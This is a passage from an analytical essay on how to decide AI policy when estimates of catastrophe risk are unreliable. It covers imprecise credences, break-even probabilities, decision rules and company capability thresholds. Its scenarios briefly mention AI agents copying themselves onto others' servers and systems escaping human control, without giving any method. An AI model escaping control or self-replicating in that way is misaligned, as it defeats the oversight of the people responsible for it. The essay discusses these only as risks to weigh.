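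Ranges also have problems. A forecaster who says "between 1% and 30%" has to choose two numbers, when choosing even one seemed arbitrary. And someone whose range is 0% to 100% can't learn from ordinary evidence. Evidence that is ten times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it isn't would change a range of 1–50% to about 9–91%, but it would leave 0–100% unchanged. Some philosophers conclude that nobody is ever ignorant enough to justify the full range.

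### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that a perfectly rational person would have only precise credences, because there is no good account of how someone with a range of credences should act. He imagines that you will be offered two bets on a claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow. You know about both bets in advance, you care only about money, and you learn nothing about H between them.

- Bet A: you lose $10 if H is true and win $15 if it is false.
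- Bet B: you win $15 if H is true and lose $10 if it is false.

Anyone who takes both bets is certain to win one and lose the other, for a net gain of $5. If p is the probability of H, the expected gain is 15 − 25p dollars from Bet A and 25p − 10 dollars from Bet B. Bet A is attractive if p is below 60%, and Bet B if p is above 40%, so a person with a precise credence will always want at least one of them.

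Suppose your credence in H ranges from 10% to 80%. Bet A has an expected gain of $12.50 at 10% and an expected loss of $5 at 80%, so it seems reasonable either to accept or to refuse it. The same is true of Bet B, which has an expected loss of $7.50 at 10% and an expected gain of $10 at 80%. But if refusing each bet is reasonable, you may refuse both and get nothing, when accepting both would have guaranteed you $5. Elga thinks that no perfectly rational person would do this.

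Elga considers several ways to avoid refusing both bets. You could bet as if your credence were the midpoint of the range, 45%, but then you might as well have a credence of 45%. You could narrow your range to fit whatever you have just done. But if it was reasonable to wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket, putting on the poncho would then make you more confident of rain, even though your choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather. Or you could make a rule never to refuse both bets. Elga answers that once Bet A is gone, the possible gains and losses from Bet B are the same whether or not you were ever offered Bet A, so your earlier refusal shouldn't matter.

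Several philosophers found a decision rule that Elga's argument had missed. Under this rule, you judge each option by its worst expected result across your range of probabilities, taking your later choices into account. If you refuse Bet A, you will later refuse Bet B too, because on its own it could have an expected loss of $7.50, and you will end up with nothing. If you accept Bet A, you will then want Bet B too, because the pair guarantees $5, so you accept both. Elga conceded in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) that his argument fails against this rule, but added that the rule has the strange consequence of sometimes requiring people to pay to avoid relevant information.

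Bradley and Steele reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong, and that a person with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think a decision rule may legitimately permit someone to refuse both bets. Even if no decision rule worked, imprecise credences could still accurately describe what someone believes, according to the same article.

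The last reply is persuasive when someone only wants to report an opinion about AI. Elga's argument concerns a perfectly rational person and gives no reason to think that a researcher who can't choose between 1% and 20% would become more reliable by saying 7%. But he is right that a range alone doesn't settle what to do. If a government's advisers report a range of 1–20%, the government still needs a rule for acting on it, and different rules may lead to opposite policies.

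### What confidence in an estimate means

Intelligence agencies have long had to report ignorance to people who must act. In spring 2011, American officials debated whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, report that estimates ran from 30 or 40% up to 95%, and that President Obama found the discussion confusing, even misleading. They argue that officials can always condense a range of probabilities into one clearer estimate. For example, an official who thought 40% and 95% were equally likely to be right could say 67.5%.

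This single number is the one to use for an immediate bet, but it doesn't show how good the estimate is. American intelligence reports therefore state a level of confidence beside the probability. The official guidelines define confidence by several factors, including the number of sources and the gaps in knowledge, which makes "low confidence" hard to interpret. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) separates three questions that "confidence" can cover.

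The first question is how reliable the available evidence is, meaning how far an estimate rests on facts about the case instead of prior assumptions. A doctor may tell a patient that she is unlikely to have a certain disease because it is rare, or because a long series of tests came back negative. The probability could be the same, but only the tests are evidence about this patient. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, analysts concluded that Saddam Hussein was probably pursuing nuclear weapons, but their published reports didn't make clear how much this depended on prior beliefs. In 2007 the head of the CIA, Michael Hayden, told President Bush that a site in Syria was surely part of a weapons programme, but that he had low confidence in this judgement because he couldn't find the programme's other parts. Bush decided not to attack the site.

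An assessment can also state how widely reasonable opinions differ and how much new information would change the estimate. Suppose two people both put the risk of AI catastrophe at 10%. One expects a research project to change her estimate next year, with a one-in-six chance that it rises to 55% and a five-in-six chance that it falls to 1%. The other expects his estimate to stay at 10% for decades. Only the first has much reason to wait for more evidence before taking an expensive step.

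*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* applies this scheme to AI and finds that the forecasts do badly on both the evidence and the range of opinion. That seems right, since Joseph Carlsmith and Nate Soares reached estimates of 5% and 77% from much the same argument. Narayanan and Kapoor don't rate the forecasts on responsiveness to new evidence. Good evidence about whether alignment methods work on very capable systems could change many people's estimates drastically, but the concerned and sceptical forecasters expected even the answer to their best question to bring their estimates only about one percentage point closer by 2030.

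Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether people can use these distinctions. In one experiment, each of the three kinds of confidence separately influenced how national security professionals judged high-stakes decisions. In another, people without training consistently told the three kinds apart when making political forecasts. This is some evidence that the public can understand statements more complicated than a percentage, although it doesn't show that people judge their own confidence correctly.

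The economist Charles Manski has argued that policy analysts should report intervals instead of feigning certainty. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) recommend stating whether the knowledge behind an estimate is strong, moderate or weak. They stress that the strength of this knowledge is different from the quality of the work. An honest and careful study of AI catastrophe could still rest on weak knowledge, because no stronger knowledge is available.

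### How people hear the numbers

A careful statement of uncertainty is useful only if the audience understands it. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that experts' knowledge has little practical value unless its recipients know how sound it is. Some analysts prefer vague words because they fear that precise numbers will mislead decision-makers, but *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) points out that researchers have rarely tested such claims rigorously.

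People can interpret the same P(doom) very differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her view techno-optimistic because her figure was only 15%, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. If she meant extinction, that is an expected loss of more than 1.2 billion lives. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone a techno-optimist only if their figure were about a thousandth of hers, or roughly 1 in 6,700. Khan may have considered 15% optimistic because she was comparing herself with people who gave much higher numbers.

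Narayanan and Kapoor think most people sort very small and very large numbers into rough categories such as "insignificant". They complain that experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They would rather drop the numbers, which would remove the false precision. But listeners would also lose the chance to notice when one person calls "optimistic" a level of risk that another would consider an emergency.

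One remedy is to compare a probability with something familiar, such as the coin tosses Wilson and colleagues suggest. A range of 25–50% runs from the chance of two heads in a row to the chance of heads on one toss. Khan's 15% is slightly more than the chance of three heads in a row. The comparison makes the size of the number easier to grasp, but it may also lead readers to think the number is as well founded as the odds of a coin toss.

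Belief and Plausibility could easily mislead people too. Lohn thinks their familiar names will help, and expects that very high Plausibility figures may lead to more aggressive policies. But most people use "plausible" to mean "fairly likely". A newspaper given the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] could truthfully report that the Plausibility of an AI catastrophe is 99.7%, and many readers would take this as a prediction of doom, even though the same triplet puts the Plausibility of no catastrophe at 99.9%.

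## Deciding what to do without a reliable probability

A government whose advisers put the risk of AI catastrophe anywhere between 1% and 20% doesn't always have to find out who is right. A precaution that is worth its cost at 1% is also worth it at 20%, so the disagreement doesn't affect the choice. The government only needs to know the probability at which the precaution becomes worth its cost, and whether all the estimates fall on the same side of that threshold.

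### The break-even probability

Suppose a precaution costs C and cuts the probability of a catastrophe by a fraction r, and the catastrophe would cause a loss L. Let p be the probability of the catastrophe if nobody takes the precaution. The expected loss is then pL without the precaution and p(1 − r)L with it, but the second case also costs C. The precaution is worthwhile if

C + p(1 − r)L < pL

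Subtracting p(1 − r)L from both sides leaves C < prL, so the condition is

p > C / (rL)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Suppose a programme costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk of extinction by 10%. If each of 8 billion people is valued at $1 million, extinction is a loss of $8,000 trillion, and the break-even probability is 1 / (0.1 × 8,000), or 0.125%.

A million dollars per life is a low figure. American regulators use about $10 million, which would lower the threshold to 0.0125%. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), on lawsuits against particle accelerators, values a year of one person's life at $129,000 and multiplies this by the world's population and the number of years the Earth has left. With six billion people, each year comes to $774 trillion, so counting a thousand years would give a loss almost a hundred times as large as $8,000 trillion. Anyone can make the threshold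 as low as they like by counting enough future generations, so a case for action is more convincing if it succeeds with the low figure.

Most published estimates of extinction or existential catastrophe are above the 0.125% threshold. The median in AI Impacts' 2024 survey of AI researchers was 10%, Joseph Carlsmith's original estimate was 5%, and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave 0.38%. The sceptics in the 2023 study ended at 0.12%, just below the threshold. The low end of Zachary Freitas-Groff's range, 0.01%, is well below it.

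The break-even probability is higher for smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel considered a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. If that is a tenth of the loss from extinction, the break-even probability is 1.25%. The panel's estimate of 0.3% by 2030 is too low to justify the programme, but its estimate of 2% by 2050 is high enough, provided the programme would still be reducing the risk in the 2040s.

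### How well the precaution works

The threshold is just as sensitive to r, and nobody has measured how much any policy would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. If the $1 trillion programme cut the risk by only 1%, the break-even probability would be 1.25%, and the superforecasters' estimate would no longer justify it. If it cut the risk by 0.1%, the threshold would be 12.5%, above the AI researchers' median.

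A precaution can also make things worse, for example by letting a more careless developer take the lead. Then r is negative, and a higher p makes the precaution more harmful. If r doesn't depend on p, someone unsure of its value can use an average. Suppose a policy has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by 30% and a 40% chance of raising it by 20%. The average is a 10% cut. If the chances are swapped, the average is zero, and the policy isn't worth paying for at any level of risk.

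Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford, makes a fuller calculation of this kind in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. His main calculation counts only people now alive, and he finds that valuing future generations even modestly would justify substantially more spending.

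In his main example, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction within about ten years, and no amount of money can remove more than half of that risk. He assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%.

Jones also finds cases where the best amount to spend is nothing, mainly when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. Under the assumptions of his main example, his equations imply that this is the case if the initial risk is below about 0.24%. If spending a year's GDP would eliminate 5% of the removable risk, rather than the half he assumes, that threshold rises to more than 3%. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) quotes Jones as saying that a probability of 1% is enough to justify economically large action. He is right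 if his assumption about the effectiveness of spending is roughly correct, but that assumption is a guess.

C should also include the benefits lost by stopping AI altogether. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) consider AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. In their main case, a planner acting for all of humanity should allow such AI only if p(doom) is below 0.28%. But they assume that extra wealth can improve people's lives only up to a limit. Without that limit, the gains could outweigh a larger risk of extinction. Jones found in earlier work that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also helped people live longer.

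### Big bang, low bar

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it.

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in its booster rockets, had warned for months that the seals might fail. The night before the launch in January 1986 was very cold, and Roger Boisjoly and four colleagues argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Thiokol's managers at first agreed and recommended a delay. NASA officials objected, and one asked whether he was supposed to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The shuttle exploded, killing all seven people aboard.

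NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure for the space shuttle. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers were far closer.

Price thinks AI should meet a much stricter standard. Airlines operate some 100,000 flights a day and have about three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. He suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. Even the sceptics' 0.12% is 12,000 times that limit.

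The shuttle is a good example of people ignoring a warning because they disliked it, but it is an unusually easy case because the engineers knew which part might fail and NASA could have waited for warmer weather. Price's slogan is about how seriously to take a danger and leaves out the cost of the response. Suppose a research programme costs $1 billion and cuts the risk of extinction by 0.1%, while a halt to AI development costs $100 trillion and cuts it by half. With L at $8,000 trillion, the research breaks even if the probability of extinction is 0.0125%, and the halt breaks even at 2.5%. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% should therefore support the research and oppose the halt.

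Price also argues that the burden of proof falls on people who dismiss the danger. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Each institution guards against the mistake it considers worse. Price thinks wrongly dismissing an existential risk is so much worse than wrongly worrying about it that critics need to be extremely sure they are right. He accuses the journal *Nature* of ignoring this difference in a 2023 editorial that dismissed talk of existential risk as fearmongering.

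### Pascal's mugging

If a large enough disaster matters however improbable it is, people could demand almost anything by inventing a sufficiently terrible threat. Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem in his 2009 story "Pascal's Mugging". A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger can always promise more.

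Suppose a stranger asks you for $20 and promises to save a quadrillion lives in another universe. If you think there is a one-in-a-quadrillion chance that he is telling the truth, the expected benefit is one life, which is well worth $20. If you lower the probability to one in a quintillion, he promises a thousand times as many lives. Anyone who decides by multiplying the two numbers will pay, though nearly everyone agrees that paying would be foolish.

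Price accepts that this is a reasonable objection to his principle but thinks it is irrelevant to AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. This is mostly a good answer. People routinely guard against unlikely harms. A reader commenting on Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay on the site AI Snake Oil remarked that nobody would want a critical part of a nuclear power plant to have a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking. The possible loss from AI is also limited if we count only people now alive, so a speaker can't keep raising it as the mugger does.

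A high *claimed* probability doesn't show that the disaster is likely, since a mugger could claim 10% too. A listener has to judge from the evidence how probable the disaster is, and Price relies on the expertise of the people who raise the alarm. They are experts on how AI systems work, but much less clearly on whether one could kill everyone. Someone who has examined the arguments and still puts the risk at one in a billion can fairly call a demand for huge sacrifices a mugging, but someone whose own estimate is 0.1% or 1% can't.

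### Why a nonzero risk is not enough

Some arguments for concern require only that the risk be above zero. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, considers the hope that a superintelligence would discover objective moral truths and therefore refrain from killing people. He doubts it but can't rule it out, so he gives it a probability between zero and one. This possibility lowers the risk of catastrophe, but he concludes that because the risk is "still nonzero", the statement that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk should count as correct.

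The reasoning is valid because Häggström defines a risk as a nonzero probability that something will go wrong. But by that definition almost anything could pose an existential risk, so identifying one isn't enough to decide what to do. If the probability were one in a trillion and the loss $8,000 trillion, eliminating the risk completely would be worth $8,000. In a footnote, Häggström says that he is not making a Pascal-style argument and that he estimates the probability at around 10% over the next hundred years. That estimate could justify a great deal of action, but it needs its own supporting arguments.

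If any chance of extinction is a decisive reason to ban advanced AI, it is also a decisive reason not to ban it, because a ban might leave humanity unable to stop a future pandemic that would cause extinction and that AI could have stopped. The only way to choose is to compare how likely the two dangers are.

### Who has to justify what

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on the opposite side from Price. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a government must justify its use of power to the people it restricts, and that a liberal democracy should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They don't object to companies using forecasts in their own decisions. But if a law forbids developers to release their models openly, some people and businesses lose much more than others, and the government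 owes them an explanation, which a forecast of 10% doesn't provide if the forecaster can't explain the number.

They therefore consider it fair to examine why forecasters might exaggerate the risk but not why they might underestimate it. High estimates need defending because people are using them to support restrictions. Low estimates would deserve the same scrutiny if people ever used them to argue for restrictions.

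The two burdens of proof are partly compatible. Price wants critics to have strong reasons before they tell everyone to stop worrying, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to have strong reasons before they coerce anyone. A government could respect both by investigating a danger seriously while hesitating to impose bans. The two still conflict when investigation isn't enough, because waiting also has consequences for people who never agreed to them.

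One weakness of the argument from legitimacy is that it also applies to people who impose a risk. If a company builds something that might kill its neighbours, the neighbours can reasonably ask for a justification, and "nobody can prove that it will" is not a very good one. Some reasonable people also reject the belief that the risk is negligible. The argument gives a good reason not to base a law on a bare number, but it doesn't show that people who impose a risk owe less explanation than people who try to prevent one.

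International lawyers discuss a similar question under the precautionary principle, which roughly permits or requires action against a serious threat before scientists are certain about it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) places AI among the threats whose existence scientists dispute. It argues that this dispute could in theory require precautionary regulation, but that opponents of regulation use it as a reason to ignore calls to regulate.

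Uncertainty also "cuts both ways", as a commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restrictions would probably increase existential risk, which would make r negative in the break-even formula. That claim needs evidence just as much as the claim that p is 10%. Another commenter fairly objected that people who want restrictions don't count the downsides of those restrictions.

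A third commenter pointed out that governments have to judge how likely a danger is, because they must decide what to sacrifice for which purpose. A minister who refuses to give a probability but spends nothing on AI safety is acting as if the risk were below some threshold. Declining to restrict AI is therefore also a policy, and its supporters should be able to say what evidence would change their minds. The need to decide still doesn't make anyone's estimate reliable.

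### Policies for any level of risk

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and are on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible. The formula shows what is attractive about this. If a policy brings other benefits worth B, its net cost is C − B, and the break-even probability becomes

p > (C − B) / (rL)

If a policy's benefits apart from reducing existential risk (B) exceed its cost (C), the policy is worthwhile at any probability of catastrophe, including zero, as long as it doesn't increase the risk. Suppose a $1 trillion programme to protect hospitals, banks and power grids from hackers prevents $1.2 trillion in losses from ordinary crime. People should support it whether or not they expect AI to cause a catastrophe.

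One of their readers asked whether these policies wouldn't also help if the risk is high. The crime-prevention programme would help, but it might not help enough. If p is 10%, cutting the risk of extinction by 1% is worth $8 trillion, in addition to the $0.2 trillion net gain from preventing crime. At the same p, a $100 trillion halt that cuts the risk by half would be worth $400 trillion, for a net gain of $300 trillion. People who put the risk at 10% would therefore have good reason to want more than the programme. Policies that everyone can support are the obvious place to start, but stopping there makes sense only if the risk is low or stronger measures don't work.

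### Four ways to choose

Economists have developed several decision rules for people who can list what might happen but can't say how likely each possibility is. They call this situation deep uncertainty, or ambiguity. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, explain three well-known rules:

- **Expected value.** Choose the action with the highest expected value. This rule still needs a probability, even if it is only a personal one.
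- **Maximin.** Choose the action whose worst possible result is the least bad.
- **Minimax regret.** For each possible situation, find how much worse an action does than the best action for that situation. Choose the action whose largest shortfall, or regret, is smallest.

The statistician Abraham Wald studied maximin in 1950. A year later, Leonard Savage criticised it for considering only the worst cases and proposed the alternative that became minimax regret. People sometimes confuse the two rules, but *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that they lead to the same choice only in special cases.

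In AI policy, both acting and failing to act can do serious harm. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers a proposed treaty to halt work towards superintelligence and lists the consequences of each mistake. If countries wrongly refuse to sign, humanity dies out. If a country wrongly signs, it gives up economic, military, scientific and medical benefits, and it may fall behind countries that refuse or cheat.

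The table below uses invented numbers to illustrate a similar choice. Extinction scores 0, the world without advanced AI scores 50, and a world with all the benefits of advanced AI scores 100. If AI turns out to be uncontrollable, safeguards have a 70% chance of preventing disaster and leaving the world at 50, so their average score is 35.

| Action | AI is controllable | AI is uncontrollable | Expected value if the chance of uncontrollable AI is 10% | Worst result | Largest regret |
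|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 100 | 0 | **90** | 0 | 50 |
| Carry on with strict safeguards | 85 | 35 | 80 | 35 | **15** |
| Halt | 50 | 50 | 50 | **50** | 50 |

Someone who maximises expected value carries on as now, someone who uses maximin halts, and someone who uses minimax regret adopts the safeguards. They agree on every number in the table, so more research into them wouldn't settle their dispute.

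Safeguards have the highest expected value if the chance of uncontrollable AI is between 30% and 70%, and a halt does if it is above 70%. These thresholds are high because the table assumes that AI could double the value of the world. If AI's full benefits raised the score only from 50 to 55, halting would be better than carrying on as now at any chance above about 9%.

Maximin gives a clear answer partly because the table uses an average for the safeguards and assumes that a halt always works. But safeguards can fail completely, and somebody could break a halt in secret. If the table included those possibilities, every action would have extinction as its worst result, and maximin would rank them all equally. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a survey of methods used in the economics of climate change, finds that maximin is often too conservative and notes that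 no method for deep uncertainty gives policymakers a unique solution.

In robust decision-making, a procedure that grew out of work at RAND, analysts test each action in many scenarios, look for the conditions in which it fails, and then try to improve it. In this example, both the safeguards and the halt pass if the minimum acceptable score is 30, but only the halt passes if it is 40. An analyst would also ask why the safeguards fail 30% of the time. Adding a rule to stop development as soon as tests find a danger might cut that to 10%, which would raise their score from 35 to 45. The procedure is useful because it can produce better options, but someone still has to decide what is acceptable.

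Climate researchers use such methods on a large scale. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares policies across 100 model structures taken from published research and ranks them by their largest regret. The models disagree, but each can calculate what a given policy would do, whereas nobody has a comparable set of working models for how a superintelligence would respond to a treaty.

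### When one extreme estimate decides

Minimax regret can also be used with a range of probabilities. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) illustrates this with a medical example. A doctor must choose between watching a patient who may be ill and giving an aggressive treatment that always works but has side effects. Suppose watching scores 100 if the patient is healthy and 0 if she is ill, and treatment scores 95 either way. A doctor who knew the probability of illness should treat whenever it was above 5%.

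Now suppose she knows only that the probability is between 1% and 20%. If she watches and it is really 20%, the expected result is 15 points worse than if she treats. If she treats and it is really 1%, the expected result is 4 points worse than if she watches. She therefore minimises her largest regret by treating. In this kind of problem, minimising the largest regret always gives the same answer as using the midpoint of the range, here 10.5%. Adam Elga would say that she might as well have had a credence of 10.5%.

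The midpoint depends only on the highest and lowest estimates, so leaving out one of them could reverse the policy. If a government applied the rule to AI and the estimates ranged from 1% to Roman Yampolskiy's 99%, the midpoint would be 50%, no matter how many experts said 2%.

Dominitz and Manski propose softening the list's boundary by giving each possibility a "degree of membership" between 0 and 1, which measures how fully it belongs on the list. They then multiply its regret by that number. Unlike probabilities, these weights don't have to add up to 1. In the doctor's problem, suppose that 1% has full membership and 99% has a weight of w. The largest weighted regret is 4 for treating and 94w for watching, so she should treat if w is above about 0.04. This stops an outlandish estimate from automatically deciding what she does. But she now has to decide whether its weight is 0.02 or 0.05,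 which may be as hard as choosing a probability.

### What each rule assumes about the system

All these rules require a list of what might happen, and decision theory doesn't explain how to make one. Dominitz and Manski think a good list should avoid both unjustified certainty and the "nihilism" of ignoring credible information. They admit that telling people to be realistic is still vague, because "realistic" is itself a vague word.

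The problem is worse when nobody has defined the system. "AI is uncontrollable" might describe a group of today's agents that copy themselves onto other people's servers, or a future superintelligence that no government could resist. Two ministers could agree on the table above while imagining different systems. They would disagree as soon as someone proposed a law, because safeguards that stop the agents might do nothing against the superintelligence.

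Each rule also depends on the definition. The break-even formula assumes that the precaution affects the same system that would cause the loss. If the danger comes from a type of AI that the law doesn't cover, r is zero, however large p is. An expected value calculation has to include the chance that such a system will ever exist. Maximin requires an upper limit on the harm it could do, and minimax regret requires knowing what would have worked best against it. Robust decision-making needs the fewest assumptions, but its scenarios still have to include something close enough to the real system.

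Dominitz and Manski add a "residual state" to cover possibilities that nobody thought to list. Since nobody can say exactly what would happen in that state, they suggest setting limits on how much better or worse one action could be than another. They interpret the precautionary principle as setting limits of this kind. The principle favours a well-understood option over one that could bring nasty surprises, which means assuming that the surprises would mostly make the second option worse.

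This assumption is reasonable for a new chemical when the old one works well enough, and fairly reasonable for a superintelligence, since people know much more about living without one. It is less obviously reasonable for a worldwide ban, because nobody has ever enforced one on a technology this valuable, and it might lead to secret projects, wars over enforcement or decades without new medicines.

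### Acting on what tests cannot rule out

AI companies already make some decisions without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. They define a dangerous ability in advance, test for it, and tighten their controls if a model has or might have it. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the critical level of cyber capability, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model at the critical level can, roughly, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter controls. On 1 September it confirmed that the model was at the critical level.

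OpenAI had taken a similar precaution in February, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having high cyber capability. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the company's threshold.

These decisions put the burden of proof on the company, as Price wants, because it has to act unless it can show that the ability is absent. They also avoid much of the trouble with definitions, since nobody has to decide whether Astra is AGI before testing whether it can break into a well-defended network. Tighter controls on one model are far less disruptive than a halt to all AI development, so they are easier to justify to the people they affect.

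But "cannot rule out" can describe very different states of knowledge. A model may have passed nearly every difficult test, or the tests may be so poor that no result would be reassuring. In the terms of evidence theory, the phrase means that Plausibility is not negligible, but it doesn't specify Belief. It also relies on an unstated probability, because no test can exclude a one-in-a-trillion chance. The company has to decide how small a chance counts as ruled out, and outsiders can't judge that decision unless the company explains it.

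The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, describes the wider problem as an "evidence dilemma". Governments may commit themselves to measures that don't work if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. The report doesn't recommend particular policies. Capability thresholds are one practical response, because a company can prepare controls in advance and apply them as soon as a test gives cause for concern.

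Rules that require a response when an AI system shows a dangerous ability work best for abilities that researchers can test directly, such as hacking. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a future system would escape all human control, so a rule to act whenever that can't be ruled out would apply to every advanced model or to none, depending on who interpreted it. A company can also change its planned response when it becomes harder to carry out. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.
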